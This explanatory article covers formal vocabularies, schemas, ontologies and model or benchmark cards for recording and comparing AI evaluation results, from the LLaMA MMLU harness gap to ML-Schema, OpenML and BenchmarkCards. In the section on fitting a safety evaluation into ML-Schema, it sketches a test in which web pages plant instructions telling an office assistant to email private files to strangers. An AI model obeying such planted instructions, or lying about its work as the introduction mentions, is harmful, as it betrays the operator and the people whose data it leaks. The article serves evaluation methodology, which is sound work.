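# Shared formal vocabularies for cataloguing and comparing AI safety evaluations

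## Why two scores with the same name may not be comparable

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where it could do harm, such as whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent or whether a coding agent will lie about its work. The evaluation includes the tasks, how the testers run them and how they score the answers. Companies, universities and government institutes run these tests separately and report the results in their own formats and under their own names. Shared formal vocabularies are an attempt to let people catalogue and compare those results. They range from an agreed list of fields for a results file to definitions precise enough for software to reason with.

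Shared vocabularies address a problem seen in 2023, when Meta's language model LLaMA 65B had two scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, on the same benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for use on many models. This one, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), tests general knowledge rather than safety, with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the two scores to argue for a common record of results.

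### The two LLaMA scores

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, kept a public ranking of models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its users noticed that LLaMA 65B stood far lower there than in Meta's own paper, *LLaMA* (2023), which gives 63.4%, and they took the matter up in a discussion thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. Hugging Face's staff then ran MMLU again on eight models with three different harnesses. A harness is the software that puts a benchmark's tasks to a model and scores the answers. The Berkeley team that created MMLU had written one of the three, Stanford University had written another (HELM), and the leaderboard itself ran on a harness from the non-profit EleutherAI. The scores below, in per cent, come from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

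| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

All three versions used the same questions and put the same five solved examples before each one, though perhaps in a different order. The prompts (the text the model receives) differed slightly. The Berkeley code opened with a line naming the subject, then gave the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". HELM added "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's harness did too, but it also left out the subject line and added "Choices:" before the options.

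The harnesses differed more in what they counted as an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The Berkeley code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, so a model whose most likely next word was "Zygote" could still be marked correct if the right letter was more probable than the other three. Under HELM the same model would have been marked wrong, because it had to produce the letter itself. EleutherAI's harness compared whole answers, letter and text together, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". It added up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the tokens in each option and chose the option with the highest sum. A setting could divide each sum by the number of tokens so that length would not affect the result.

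Hugging Face's rerun changed the prompt and the scoring method together, so it doesn't show how much of the gap each one caused. Scoring whole answers is the likelier cause, because the Berkeley code and HELM also used slightly different prompts, yet their scores for LLaMA 65B were within 0.1 points of each other.

The ranking of the models depended on which harness was used. Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B by almost four points under EleutherAI's harness but lost to it by more than six under HELM. This contradicted one participant in the thread, who had argued that the absolute number hardly mattered because every model on the leaderboard faced the same prompt and their order would stay the same. Adding a constant would not have corrected the scores, because the differences varied by model: the strong models lost points under EleutherAI's harness, LLaMA 7B barely moved, and GPT-NeoX 20B, which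 was close to the 25% expected from guessing, gained almost eight. In another reply, someone on the harness's side of the dispute argued that the choice of set-up shouldn't matter, and that "if it does matter that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

Contributors later changed EleutherAI's harness to follow the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. The leaderboard ranked more than 11,000 models and has since been archived. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reran the benchmark with the same prompts for every model except Claude, and published every prompt and prediction.

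### The cause outlived the case

The problem persists with newer models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the model Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on one of them when it had to write out its answer and 86.6% when the harness compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 showed the opposite effect, dropping from 85.9% to 59.2%. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports a wider gap on civics questions. One model scored 20.8% when the software searched its text for a letter and 93.9% when the software read only the answer the model had put in a box. In one instance, the search picked out the letter W, which was not an option.

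Some differences in set-up affect scores less than this. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* shows that four software libraries use different prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on one recent open model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions.

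An agent's score can depend on its scaffold and computing resources as well as its model. The scaffold is the software that gives the agent tools and manages its memory as it works through a task in many steps. Changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score on a well-known coding benchmark by up to 11 points and another model's by up to 15. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 points between the most and least generous allowances of computing resources, even when the model, scaffold and tasks were the same.

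Berriche and colleagues have a compact way of writing down why this happens. For a benchmark *b* and a model *m*, the score is

*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

where *D* is the dataset, *P* turns its items into prompts, *I* runs the model on them, *E* extracts and scores the answers, and *A* combines the scores into one figure. The name "MMLU" fixes *D* and leaves much of the rest open. The last two steps contain the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a number or grade. Everything else a reader needs to know in order to interpret the number is metadata: who ran the test, with which harness and version, at what temperature.

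Evaluators often leave out metadata such as the prompt and the temperature. Because of this, Epoch AI could not trace why it once measured 55% on GPQA-Diamond for a Claude model whose developer had reported 65%. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation.

Even complete metadata would not show what a score is evidence of. An evaluation's construct is the property its designers want to measure. For MMLU, it is something like broad knowledge. In safety work, it might be honesty or resistance to misuse, and people disagree far more about such properties than about the subjects of an exam.

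### One result in five forms

Suppose a laboratory sends 400 requests for harmful help to a model called Heron. Heron refuses 340, complies with 40, and returns nothing for the other 20 because the connection failed. The laboratory reports that "Heron refused 85% of harmful requests." A person can understand that sentence but can't tell from it whether the total includes the failed connections, and software can do very little with it.

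A **schema** is a specification of the fields a record has and the values each may take. Under a simple schema the laboratory would file this:

| Field | Permitted value | Entry for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | any text | Heron |
| Metric | any text | refusal rate |
| Score | number from 0 to 1 | 0.85 |
| Number of requests | whole number | 400 |
| Harness and version | any text, or "not reported" | not reported |
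| Temperature | number, or "not reported" | 0 |

The completed entry is a run record, which software can sort alongside thousands of others. Its blank harness field makes it clear that the harness is missing. But the metric field accepts any text, so the next laboratory may enter "refusals" or "declined (%)", and a search for one will miss the other.

A **controlled vocabulary** fixes this with a list of permitted terms. The metric field might accept only "refusal rate", "compliance rate" and "harm score", each with a written definition. Librarians have long used such lists. The abstract of the American standard for them, Z39.19, as reproduced by CLARIN, a European research infrastructure for language data, describes three methods: defining the scope of each term, linking synonyms, and distinguishing words that look alike but mean different things. In AI evaluation, "harness" is a word with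 more than one meaning. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) uses it for the software around an agent, which Epoch AI calls the scaffold.

A **taxonomy** arranges the terms in broader and narrower classes. NISO (2005) counts it as one type of controlled vocabulary in its Z39.19 standard. Suppose the laboratory labels some of Heron's requests "nerve agents", and the taxonomy places that term under "chemical weapons" and "chemical weapons" under "weapons". A search for all results on weapons will then find Heron's, although nobody typed the word "weapons" into its record.

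An **ontology** describes kinds of things and the relations between them in a form that software can reason over, so it can express that one model was derived from another, which classes alone cannot. Suppose it records that Heron derives from an older model, Egret, and that Egret's training data included these same 400 requests. With a rule that a derived model inherits its parent's exposure to test material, software can flag Heron's 0.85 as suspect even though no one entered that warning.

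A **crosswalk** is a table that maps the terms of one vocabulary to those of another. King's College London's *metadata glossary* describes the same practice for library and research data, where a core set of elements is mapped from one standard to another. Suppose a second laboratory records "attack success rate", the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. For Heron, this rate is 40 out of 400, or 0.10. Subtracting the refusal rate from one gives 0.15 instead, because that counts failed connections as successes. A good crosswalk would mark the two terms as related but not equivalent.

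### Format, terms and construct

Two records can match in three ways that are easy to confuse. They share a format if the same software can read both. They share terms if, for example, both use "refusal rate" for the same calculation. They share a construct if their scores measure the same property.

Two records can share a format but define their terms differently. Suppose the second laboratory repeats the test on Heron with the same requests, gets the same responses, and files a record under the same schema with the metric "refusal rate" and the score 0.89. The software accepts both records, and a chart shows a difference of four points. This difference comes only from the calculation. The second laboratory excluded the 20 failed connections and divided 340 by 380, while the first included them and divided 340 by 400.

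On one task in the cybersecurity audit, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. The benchmark excluded unreadable answers from the total, so the model scored 100%. Over all 1,000 questions, it would have scored 0.2%. As Berriche and colleagues point out, other tasks use "accuracy" to mean the share of all questions answered correctly, and readers can't see the difference when a table lists both figures as percentages.

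Suppose the two laboratories now agree on one formula, refusals divided by all requests sent. The second laboratory then writes 400 requests of its own, most of them harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Heron refuses 85% of these as well. The two records differ only in the name of the dataset, but the first 0.85 is a moderately good sign that Heron resists misuse, while the second shows that it refuses too many harmless requests to be useful. The ideal score on the second dataset would have been close to zero.

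Two scores can be comparable even if they are not recorded in a common format. If two laboratories measure the same property with the same formula but keep the results in incompatible spreadsheets, a researcher can still combine them by hand. A common format would save that researcher a great deal of work.

Schemas mainly standardize format, and controlled vocabularies mainly standardize terms. Neither by itself ensures that two evaluations measure the same construct, so it is an open empirical question whether these vocabularies in practice make evaluations easier to reproduce and their results safer to compare. A closed list also has to define terms such as "harm" or "deception" while researchers still disagree about what they should cover. If the list is widely adopted, thousands of records will use its definitions, which may settle the dispute before anyone knows how to settle it well.

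## Ontologies for machine learning experiments

Data mining researchers began building ontologies of their experiments around 2010, when a typical experiment meant training a small model on a table of data and measuring how well it predicted unseen rows. Their clearest attempt at a full ontology is ML-Schema. A community group hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, released it in October 2016.

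ML-Schema is not a W3C standard, though people sometimes call it one. The Machine Learning Schema Community Group's *ML Schema Core Specification* carries a notice that it is not on track to become one. When the group announced the release, Phil Archer (2016) of W3C replied that ML-Schema and a related vocabulary "might" together form the basis of a full working group, if W3C's members were interested.

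### From task to score

The ontology file, *Machine Learning Schema* (2016), links its classes in a chain. A Task is a formal description of work to be done on some data, such as sorting requests into harmful and harmless. An Algorithm is a method independent of any software, and an Implementation is a particular version of a program that carries it out. Most programs have hyperparameters, which the user sets before starting, and a HyperParameterSetting links a hyperparameter to its value.

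A Run is one execution of an Implementation on a computer. It takes in data and settings and produces a Model and a ModelEvaluation. The ModelEvaluation is a value, such as 0.91, attached to an EvaluationMeasure, such as accuracy. An EvaluationProcedure is a technique for testing, such as cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests each part with a model trained on the others. An EvaluationSpecification joins a measure to a procedure and defines the Task they belong to.

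EvaluationSpecification is the most important class for comparing scores, because results with different specifications measure different things. It is also the class the group described worst. Its definition in the file is copied word for word from EvaluationProcedure, so readers must infer its purpose from its relations.

### One experiment in fifteen statements

ML-Schema stores facts as statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose the laboratory that tested Heron builds a filter to block harmful requests before they reach Heron. The laboratory trains a random forest (a method that combines the votes of many decision trees) on labelled requests, and the filter sorts 91% of them correctly in ten-fold cross-validation.

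| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| run-17 | achieves | filter-task |
| filter-task | definedOn | requests-A |
| run-17 | hasInput | requests-A |
| run-17 | executes | forest-code-1.4 |
| forest-code-1.4 | implements | random-forest |
| run-17 | hasInput | setting-1 |
| setting-1 | specifiedBy | number-of-trees |
| setting-1 | hasValue | 200 |
| run-17 | hasOutput | filter-1 |
| run-17 | hasOutput | score-17 |
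| score-17 | specifiedBy | accuracy |
| score-17 | hasValue | 0.91 |
| spec-1 | defines | filter-task |
| spec-1 | hasPart | accuracy |
| spec-1 | hasPart | ten-fold-cross-validation |

Now suppose someone wants to know which settings people have used, in any program, when a random forest scored above 0.9 for accuracy under ten-fold cross-validation. In SPARQL, the standard query language for such statements, the core of the question looks like this:

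```
?spec     hasPart      ten-fold-cross-validation .
?spec     defines      ?task .
?run      achieves     ?task .
?run      executes     ?program .
?program  implements   random-forest .
?run      hasInput     ?setting .
?setting  specifiedBy  ?parameter .
?setting  hasValue     ?value .
?run      hasOutput    ?score .
?score    specifiedBy  accuracy .
?score    hasValue     ?result .
FILTER (?result > 0.9)
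```

Each word with a question mark is an unknown, and the software returns every combination of facts that fits the pattern. A spreadsheet with one row per run would need a column for every hyperparameter of every program, and nearly all of those cells would be empty. Its user would also have to know which programs are random forests under other names. A database with several linked tables could handle the query well enough, so the main reason to use an ontology is to combine facts from organisations that never agreed on a common table structure.

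In *MLSea*, Dasoulas, Yang and Dimou extended ML-Schema and used the result to convert the contents of OpenML, Kaggle and Papers with Code, three websites where people share machine learning work, into statements. By November 2023 they had more than 1.44 billion. One of their queries finds the image dataset CIFAR-10 on all three sites, along with its tasks, code and papers, in 12 seconds.

The three sites now share a set of relations, but a user would still have to work out which of their datasets are the same. The query finds CIFAR-10 by searching labels and descriptions for the name, and one of the three rows printed in the paper is for a different dataset, CIFAR-FS. The Kaggle row has code but no task or paper, and the OpenML row has a task but no code or paper.

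### Where the older vocabularies fail to line up

ML-Schema's designers wanted it to serve as a bridge between four earlier vocabularies. OntoDM-core (2014) covers data mining in general and borrows its upper levels from an ontology of biomedical investigations. Exposé (2010) describes machine learning experiments. DMOP (2015) goes into the inner workings of algorithms, such as their assumptions and cost functions, so that software can learn which algorithm suits which problem. MEX (2015) is a deliberately small vocabulary for exchanging basic results. Publio, Esteves and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Schema*, mapped 21 terms to all four. These are the rows that bear most on evaluation:

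| ML-Schema | OntoDM-core | DMOP | Exposé | MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Data mining task | DM-Task | Task | ExperimentConfiguration |
| Algorithm | Data mining algorithm | DM-Algorithm | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| Implementation | Data mining algorithm | DM-Operator | Algorithm implementation | none |
| Study | Investigation | none | none | Experiment |
| Experiment | none | DM-Experiment | Experiment | none |
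| ModelEvaluation | Generalization evaluation | ModelPerformance | Evaluation | none |
| EvaluationMeasure | Evaluation datum | ModelEvaluationMeasure | Evaluation measure | PerformanceMeasure |
| EvaluationSpecification | none | none | none | none |
| EvaluationProcedure | Evaluation algorithm | ModelEvaluationAlgorithm | Performance Estimation | none |

Only seven of the 21 terms have a counterpart in all four vocabularies. Matching terms by name can mislead, because "Experiment" in Exposé corresponds to ML-Schema's Experiment, but "Experiment" in MEX corresponds to ML-Schema's Study, which is a larger unit. OntoDM-core has the same entry for Algorithm and Implementation, so a record translated into it and back could lose the difference between a method and a particular version of a program. That difference caused the problem with the LLaMA scores, where three programs implemented one benchmark.

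None of the four vocabularies has a term matching EvaluationSpecification, the combination of measure and testing procedure that makes two scores comparable. All four can express that a model scored 0.91 for accuracy, and three can also name the testing procedure.

The mapping also leaves open how close each match is. A Task and an ExperimentConfiguration sound like different things, since the first is the work to be done and the second is how someone has set it up. Newer crosswalk formats label each match as exact or broader and give it a confidence score. Gesese, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Metadata for Machine Learning Models and Datasets* that experts still have to make good mappings of this kind by hand.

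### A safety evaluation in ML-Schema

Suppose the laboratory turns Heron into an office assistant that can read web pages and send email. Its system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) requires it to keep the company's files private. In each of 50 scenarios, a web page contains a planted instruction to email a file to a stranger. A second model, the judge, reads the log of the assistant's actions and decides whether it leaked anything. The assistant leaks in six scenarios. The test assumes a threat model, a description of who might attack the system and what they can do. Here the attacker is an outsider who can edit web pages but can't change the system prompt.

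| Part of the evaluation | Nearest class | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Heron, already trained | Model | Poor: a Model comes out of a Run, and no relation is meant for putting one in |
| Email and browser tools | Software | Poor: no class for an agent's tools or permissions |
| System prompt | HyperParameterSetting | Partial: stored as a value, like any number |
| Temperature of 0 | HyperParameterSetting | Good |
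| Scenarios and web pages | Dataset | Good, apart from the attack they contain |
| Log of the assistant's actions | none | A Run's listed outputs are a Model and a ModelEvaluation |
| Judge model | EvaluationProcedure | Poor: no relation links a procedure to a model, so the judge's version and prompt have no place |
| Threat model | none | Free text only |
| Leak rate of 0.12 | ModelEvaluation | Good |

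The ontology fits the ordinary parts of the test well, but mostly not the parts that make it a safety test. Run poses a deeper problem because the file states that every Run outputs at least one Model, which is true of training. Testing Heron produces no new model, but software reasoning from the ontology would infer that one must exist.

ML-Schema allows extensions, so one laboratory could add classes called Judge and Transcript while another might add Grader and Trace, and the two would then need a crosswalk. Oracle's *Open Agent Specification Evaluation (Agent Spec Eval)*, a specification for software that tests agents, has different basic components. It defines evaluators alongside metrics and datasets, and it can work with a companion format that records an agent's tool use. Threat models belong more to the separate ontologies of AI risk.

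### What the journal's reviewers objected to

The *Semantic Web Journal* rejected a longer paper on the ontology, *ML-Schema*, by Publio, Lawrynowicz and colleagues, in 2019 after two rounds of review. Stefan Dietze, the only reviewer to sign, thought the effort worthwhile but was disappointed to find no proof that anyone had shared real experiments in the format three years after its release. Dietze also asked whether a Run meant training a model or testing it. According to Dietze's second review, the authors answered that ML-Schema covered only training. An ontology limited to training is a poor starting point for safety evaluations, which usually test a model that somebody else has trained.

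Dietze also objected to how the paper distinguished classes, or kinds of things, from individual things. The paper treated root-mean-square error, a common measure of error, as an individual, while Dietze expected a class with particular values under it. If one laboratory records a measure as a class and another records it as an individual, a query written for one laboratory's data may find nothing in the other's.

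An anonymous reviewer opened the machine-readable version of an OpenML page to check the paper's statement that OpenML used the ontology, and found no sign of it. In the second round, a reviewer objected that the design of the revised *ML-Schema* was essentially OpenML's own data model, and that there were still only a few examples rather than a body of data to query. Dietze noted that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and transfer learning (adapting a model trained for one purpose to another) were missing. Both are now central to building chatbots. One reviewer in each round recommended acceptance. The favourable first-round review cited W3C's backing, which was weaker than the reviewer seems to have believed.

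Dasoulas and colleagues later supplied the missing data in their 1.44 billion statements. Their work also showed that ML-Schema recorded tasks, algorithms and measures as free text, with no controlled vocabulary, a gap the reviewers had not discussed at length. Dasoulas and colleagues had to add eight taxonomies with a total of 4,532 terms, including 86 evaluation measures.

### What OpenML took from the ontologies

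These ontologies had their largest practical effect on OpenML. The platform drew on Exposé to design its database. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenML* that ML-Schema, which grew partly out of Exposé, still supplies the vocabulary for the platform's datasets, tasks, runs and "flows" (roughly, implementations). This is compatible with what the anonymous reviewer found, since the concepts organise the site while the metadata sits in an ordinary database.

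An OpenML task specifies a dataset and which of its rows are for training and which for testing. Users train models on their own computers and upload the predictions, and OpenML's server calculates accuracy and other measures from them. All accuracy figures for a task therefore use the same formula and test rows, which rules out the kind of disagreement that gave Heron refusal rates of both 0.85 and 0.89. This works because the predictions are labels or numbers that a server can compare with the correct answers. With free text from a chatbot, someone must first decide what counts as a refusal.

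Researchers use OpenML's datasets far more often than they contribute results. Bischl and colleagues reviewed 1,528 papers published up to 2024 that cite OpenML. Of these, 73.8% used its datasets, 4.3% used experimental results stored there, and 1.8%, or 27 papers, uploaded their own results. A core member of the OpenML project co-authored 74% of those 27, which leaves about seven papers from everyone else in a decade. The site still holds about ten million runs because a few groups upload results automatically and in bulk.

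The paper offers two explanations. Researchers get little credit for depositing results, and OpenML accepts a result only if the user links it to an existing task and flow, a requirement the paper calls a substantial hurdle. That requirement also makes the results interpretable, so dropping it would bring in more records but make each one less useful.

### The Intelligence Task Ontology

Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) at the Medical University of Vienna built the Intelligence Task Ontology from results that volunteers and software had already collected on Papers with Code, so they did not have to ask researchers for anything. They describe it in *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks*. The ontology holds 26,495 results on 3,633 benchmark datasets, from papers published between 2000 and August 2021. Its 1,100 classes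 of "AI process" form a hierarchy in which a class can have two parents, so answering questions about images comes under both language and vision.

Much of the labour went into standardising names. Contributors to Papers with Code had typed more than 800 different strings for metrics, including over 60 variants of some metrics. Two experts spent several months sorting tasks and metrics by hand. This allowed them to merge variant spellings, but not to check that every paper had calculated a metric in the same way.

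The cleaned-up hierarchy made a new kind of study possible. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, traced the best results on 3,765 benchmarks and found that only about half had results from three or more dates. To compare progress across different metrics, they expressed each new record as a share of all the progress on that benchmark so far:

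*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) / (*M* − *A*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the new record, *R*ᵢ₋₁ the one before it, *A* the first result and *M* the latest. A benchmark whose records go 60, 70, 80 gets two improvements of 0.5, and so does one whose records go 60, 61, 62. The formula therefore shows when progress came but not how much there was. Blagec and colleagues planned to keep importing data from Papers with Code, but that site has since closed.

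### Croissant and the price of adoption

Croissant, the format that did spread, describes much less. It is a vocabulary for the metadata of datasets, such as their files, columns and licences. It extends schema.org, a vocabulary that millions of web pages already use to describe their contents to search engines. According to *Croissant* (2024), the format doesn't require any change to the data, so a repository can add it to existing datasets. Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML supported it from its launch (Google Research's *Croissant* announcement).

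MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind the Croissant metadata format, counts 700,000 datasets that use it. The Open Data Institute (ODI) puts the number at over 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Either way, the number is high more because a handful of platforms generate the metadata automatically than because hundreds of thousands of researchers chose to use the format.

Gesese and colleagues scored eleven metadata standards in November 2025, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1 on five criteria. ML-Schema, OntoDM-core, Exposé, DMOP and MEX all got 1 for semantic expressiveness and 0 for adoption by research platforms. Model cards, which are short documents written for human readers, got 0 for expressiveness and 1 for adoption. Croissant got 1 on both, so the scores don't show a simple trade-off between the two. But the expressiveness score reflects only whether a standard supports formal languages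 that software can reason with, not how much of an experiment it can describe, and Croissant can describe far less than ML-Schema. The work each format requires probably explains adoption better than expressiveness does. A platform can produce Croissant metadata from files it already holds, whereas an ML-Schema record of a run requires facts that only the experimenter knows.

Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), published in January, revives some of the older ambitions as options. A dataset's publisher can record its origins using PROV-O, a W3C vocabulary for provenance, and can link a column to a term in an outside ontology. But Croissant still documents only the dataset (*D* in the formula from Berriche and colleagues) and leaves out the evaluation's prompts, model settings and scoring. Recent projects that do record these details, such as *Every Eval Ever*,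 use a plain schema in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

In 2026, ML-Schema is mainly a reference point for specialised ontologies, and the links can be loose. *Describing and Organizing Semantic Web and Machine Learning Systems in the SWeMLS-KG* (2023) built its own ontology and noted that ML-Schema's Experiment was "comparable" to its System. *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which covers models that predict the forces between atoms, has a closer link. It aligns its terms with ML-Schema and five other sets of vocabularies, and its first collection of data covers 20 papers. An AI agent helped extract the facts from those papers. Similar work took two experts in Vienna several months. If agents can do it reliably, they may greatly reduce the labour that held back the detailed ontologies, though people would still have to agree on the classes.

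## Model cards, benchmark datasheets and reporting checklists

Model cards spread, unlike the detailed ontologies. They go back to two proposals. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a questionnaire for people who release a dataset, covering where the data came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed something similar for trained models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang, Rajani and colleagues, traces the model card to food nutrition labels and to the datasheets that come with electronic components.

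*Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that a model card covers a model's intended use, performance measures and ethical considerations. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) gives more specific standard headings, including the model's developer, date, version and type, as well as the datasets used for evaluation, the reasons for choosing them and how the developer prepared them.

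A model card has free text under each heading, so software can do as little with it as with the laboratory's one-sentence report on Heron.

In practice the headings vary as well. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names across the documentation of five leading companies' models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Usage information appeared under 97 of these names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. Software grouped the names by matching similar phrases, so the counts are approximate. Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every important model should report in JSON.

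### How much of a card people fill in

In October 2022 Hugging Face hosted 74,970 model repositories, and 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Liang and colleagues searched the cards for keywords to see which sections were filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
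| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

Even among the most popular models, more than half the cards had no evaluation section. The sections that did exist often described the test data without giving a result. The environmental impact section was the rarest, and in 542 of 639 cases a model-building tool supplied its text from a template.

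Writing a model card does not take long if the writer only has to describe the model. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards of this kind for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, averaging 40 minutes each, and the models' weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with a control group of 92. Filling in an evaluation section takes much longer if nobody has run the evaluation.

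Newer measurements don't establish a trend. Mamirov and colleagues report that more than 90% of their 100 cards covered evaluation metrics, compared with the 15.4% that Liang and colleagues found three years earlier. Part of the difference may be progress, but Liang and colleagues looked for a section in every card on the site, while Mamirov and colleagues looked for the topic in a small, deliberately varied sample. About 65% of the 100 cards mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

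Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a third method. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. They ran a generator for such inventories on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator gives each inventory a score out of 100:

score = *P* × Σ (fields present in category *i* ÷ fields in category *i*) × *W*ᵢ

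*W*ᵢ is the weight of a category and *P* is a penalty for missing important fields. The average score was 54.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata about the inventory | 20 | 40% |
| Basic identity and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.5% |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% |

The documentation category covers what a safety reader would want, such as evaluation, limitations and ethical considerations, and no model had more than half of it. Every inventory has the required fields, such as a serial number and the file format version, and the metadata share hardly varied. Almost any model therefore gets about 28 points before penalties, whatever its author wrote about safety. The generator can also count only what it extracts, so it may miss a limitation described under an unusual heading.

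Documentation from the large companies is fuller. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models with a scheme that gives more weight to safety. Three language models voted on whether each topic had detailed, superficial or no coverage. Companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%. The largest gap was deception, which is worth 4 points per model and lost 148 of a possible 200 points. The scheme also gives 4 points to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and 1 to refusals, though a different committee might well have reversed those weights.

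### A card for the benchmark itself

Evaluation is one item to report on a model card. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) points out that model cards have room for a score but no structured place to record how the developer obtained it. Several groups have therefore designed cards that describe the tests themselves.

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) offers a template with 30 fields in six sections: basic details, purpose and users, data, methodology, targeted risks, and ethical and legal matters. The template uses an existing vocabulary, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, for the risks and accepts free text in every other field.

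One of the two worked examples is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man, followed by a question about which of them is forgetful. If the passage gives no clue, the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. Other passages do contain the answer. The table gives 16 of the card's entries, slightly shortened. The last column, added here, classifies entries as facts, which a stranger could check by opening the dataset or its paper, or judgements, on which two informed people could differ.

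| Field | Entry for BBQ | Fact or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, with extensions in Korean, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish | Fact |
| Tasks | Questions with ambiguous and unambiguous contexts | Fact |
| Source | Hand-written templates based on social biases | Fact |
| Size | 58,492 examples | Fact |
| Annotation | Validation by crowdworkers | Fact |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | Fact |
| Metrics | Accuracy and two bias scores | Fact |
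| Calculation | Bias score: share of answers other than "unknown" that match a social bias | Fact, but it depends on a judgement of what counts as a bias |
| Baseline results | UnifiedQA, RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 | Fact |
| Goal | Measure social biases in question-answering models | Judgement, if read as a claim that BBQ succeeds |
| Interpretation | A higher bias score means stronger reliance on social biases | Judgement |
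| Limitations | Certain bias categories and US English only | Fact about coverage; judgement about what else to list |
| Out-of-scope uses | Deploying models without addressing biases | Judgement |
| Risk categories | Biases related to age, gender, race, religion and other groups | Judgement |
| Potential harm | Perpetuating harmful stereotypes | Judgement |
| Compliance with regulations | "Ensured for publicly released data" | Judgement in the form of a fact |

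A machine could compare only the factual entries across benchmarks, and most of these concern the data. The entries that matter most for a safety decision are mostly judgements, and some are weak. The compliance entry names no regulation. The entry on out-of-scope uses describes a misuse of a model, but the field is meant for misuses of the benchmark. Factual entries can also be incomplete. The card lists two bias scores but gives only one formula.

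To test the format, Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o mini draft 100 cards from benchmark papers and then sent the cards to the benchmarks' authors. Of the 25 who replied, ten found everything correct or wanted only minor clarifications. Others corrected dataset sizes, links and descriptions of methods, and some thought the listed risks didn't apply to their benchmark. The team also interviewed ten benchmark users, most of them doctoral students or postdocs. The interviewees liked the consistent layout, but more than half asked for an example question with its answer and an explicit comparison with similar benchmarks, both missing from the card.

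These interviews are decent evidence that people find the cards convenient. They don't show that cards lead people to choose better benchmarks, because no participant had to choose a benchmark both with and without using a card.

### Drafting cards by machine

Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-BenchmarkCard*, automated the drafting and added a check against the sources. Their software works in three phases.

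1. It gathers material on a benchmark from Unitxt (a library of evaluation code), from Hugging Face and from the benchmark's paper.
2. A language model fills in the template of Sokol and colleagues from this material, and a second tool adds risks from a fixed taxonomy.
3. The software splits the card into small statements, finds the passages in the sources that bear on each one, and scores how well they support it.

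The support score runs from 0, where the sources contradict the statement, to 1, where they support it. A score around 0.5 means the sources are inconclusive. Low-scoring statements go either to a person or back to the language model for another attempt.

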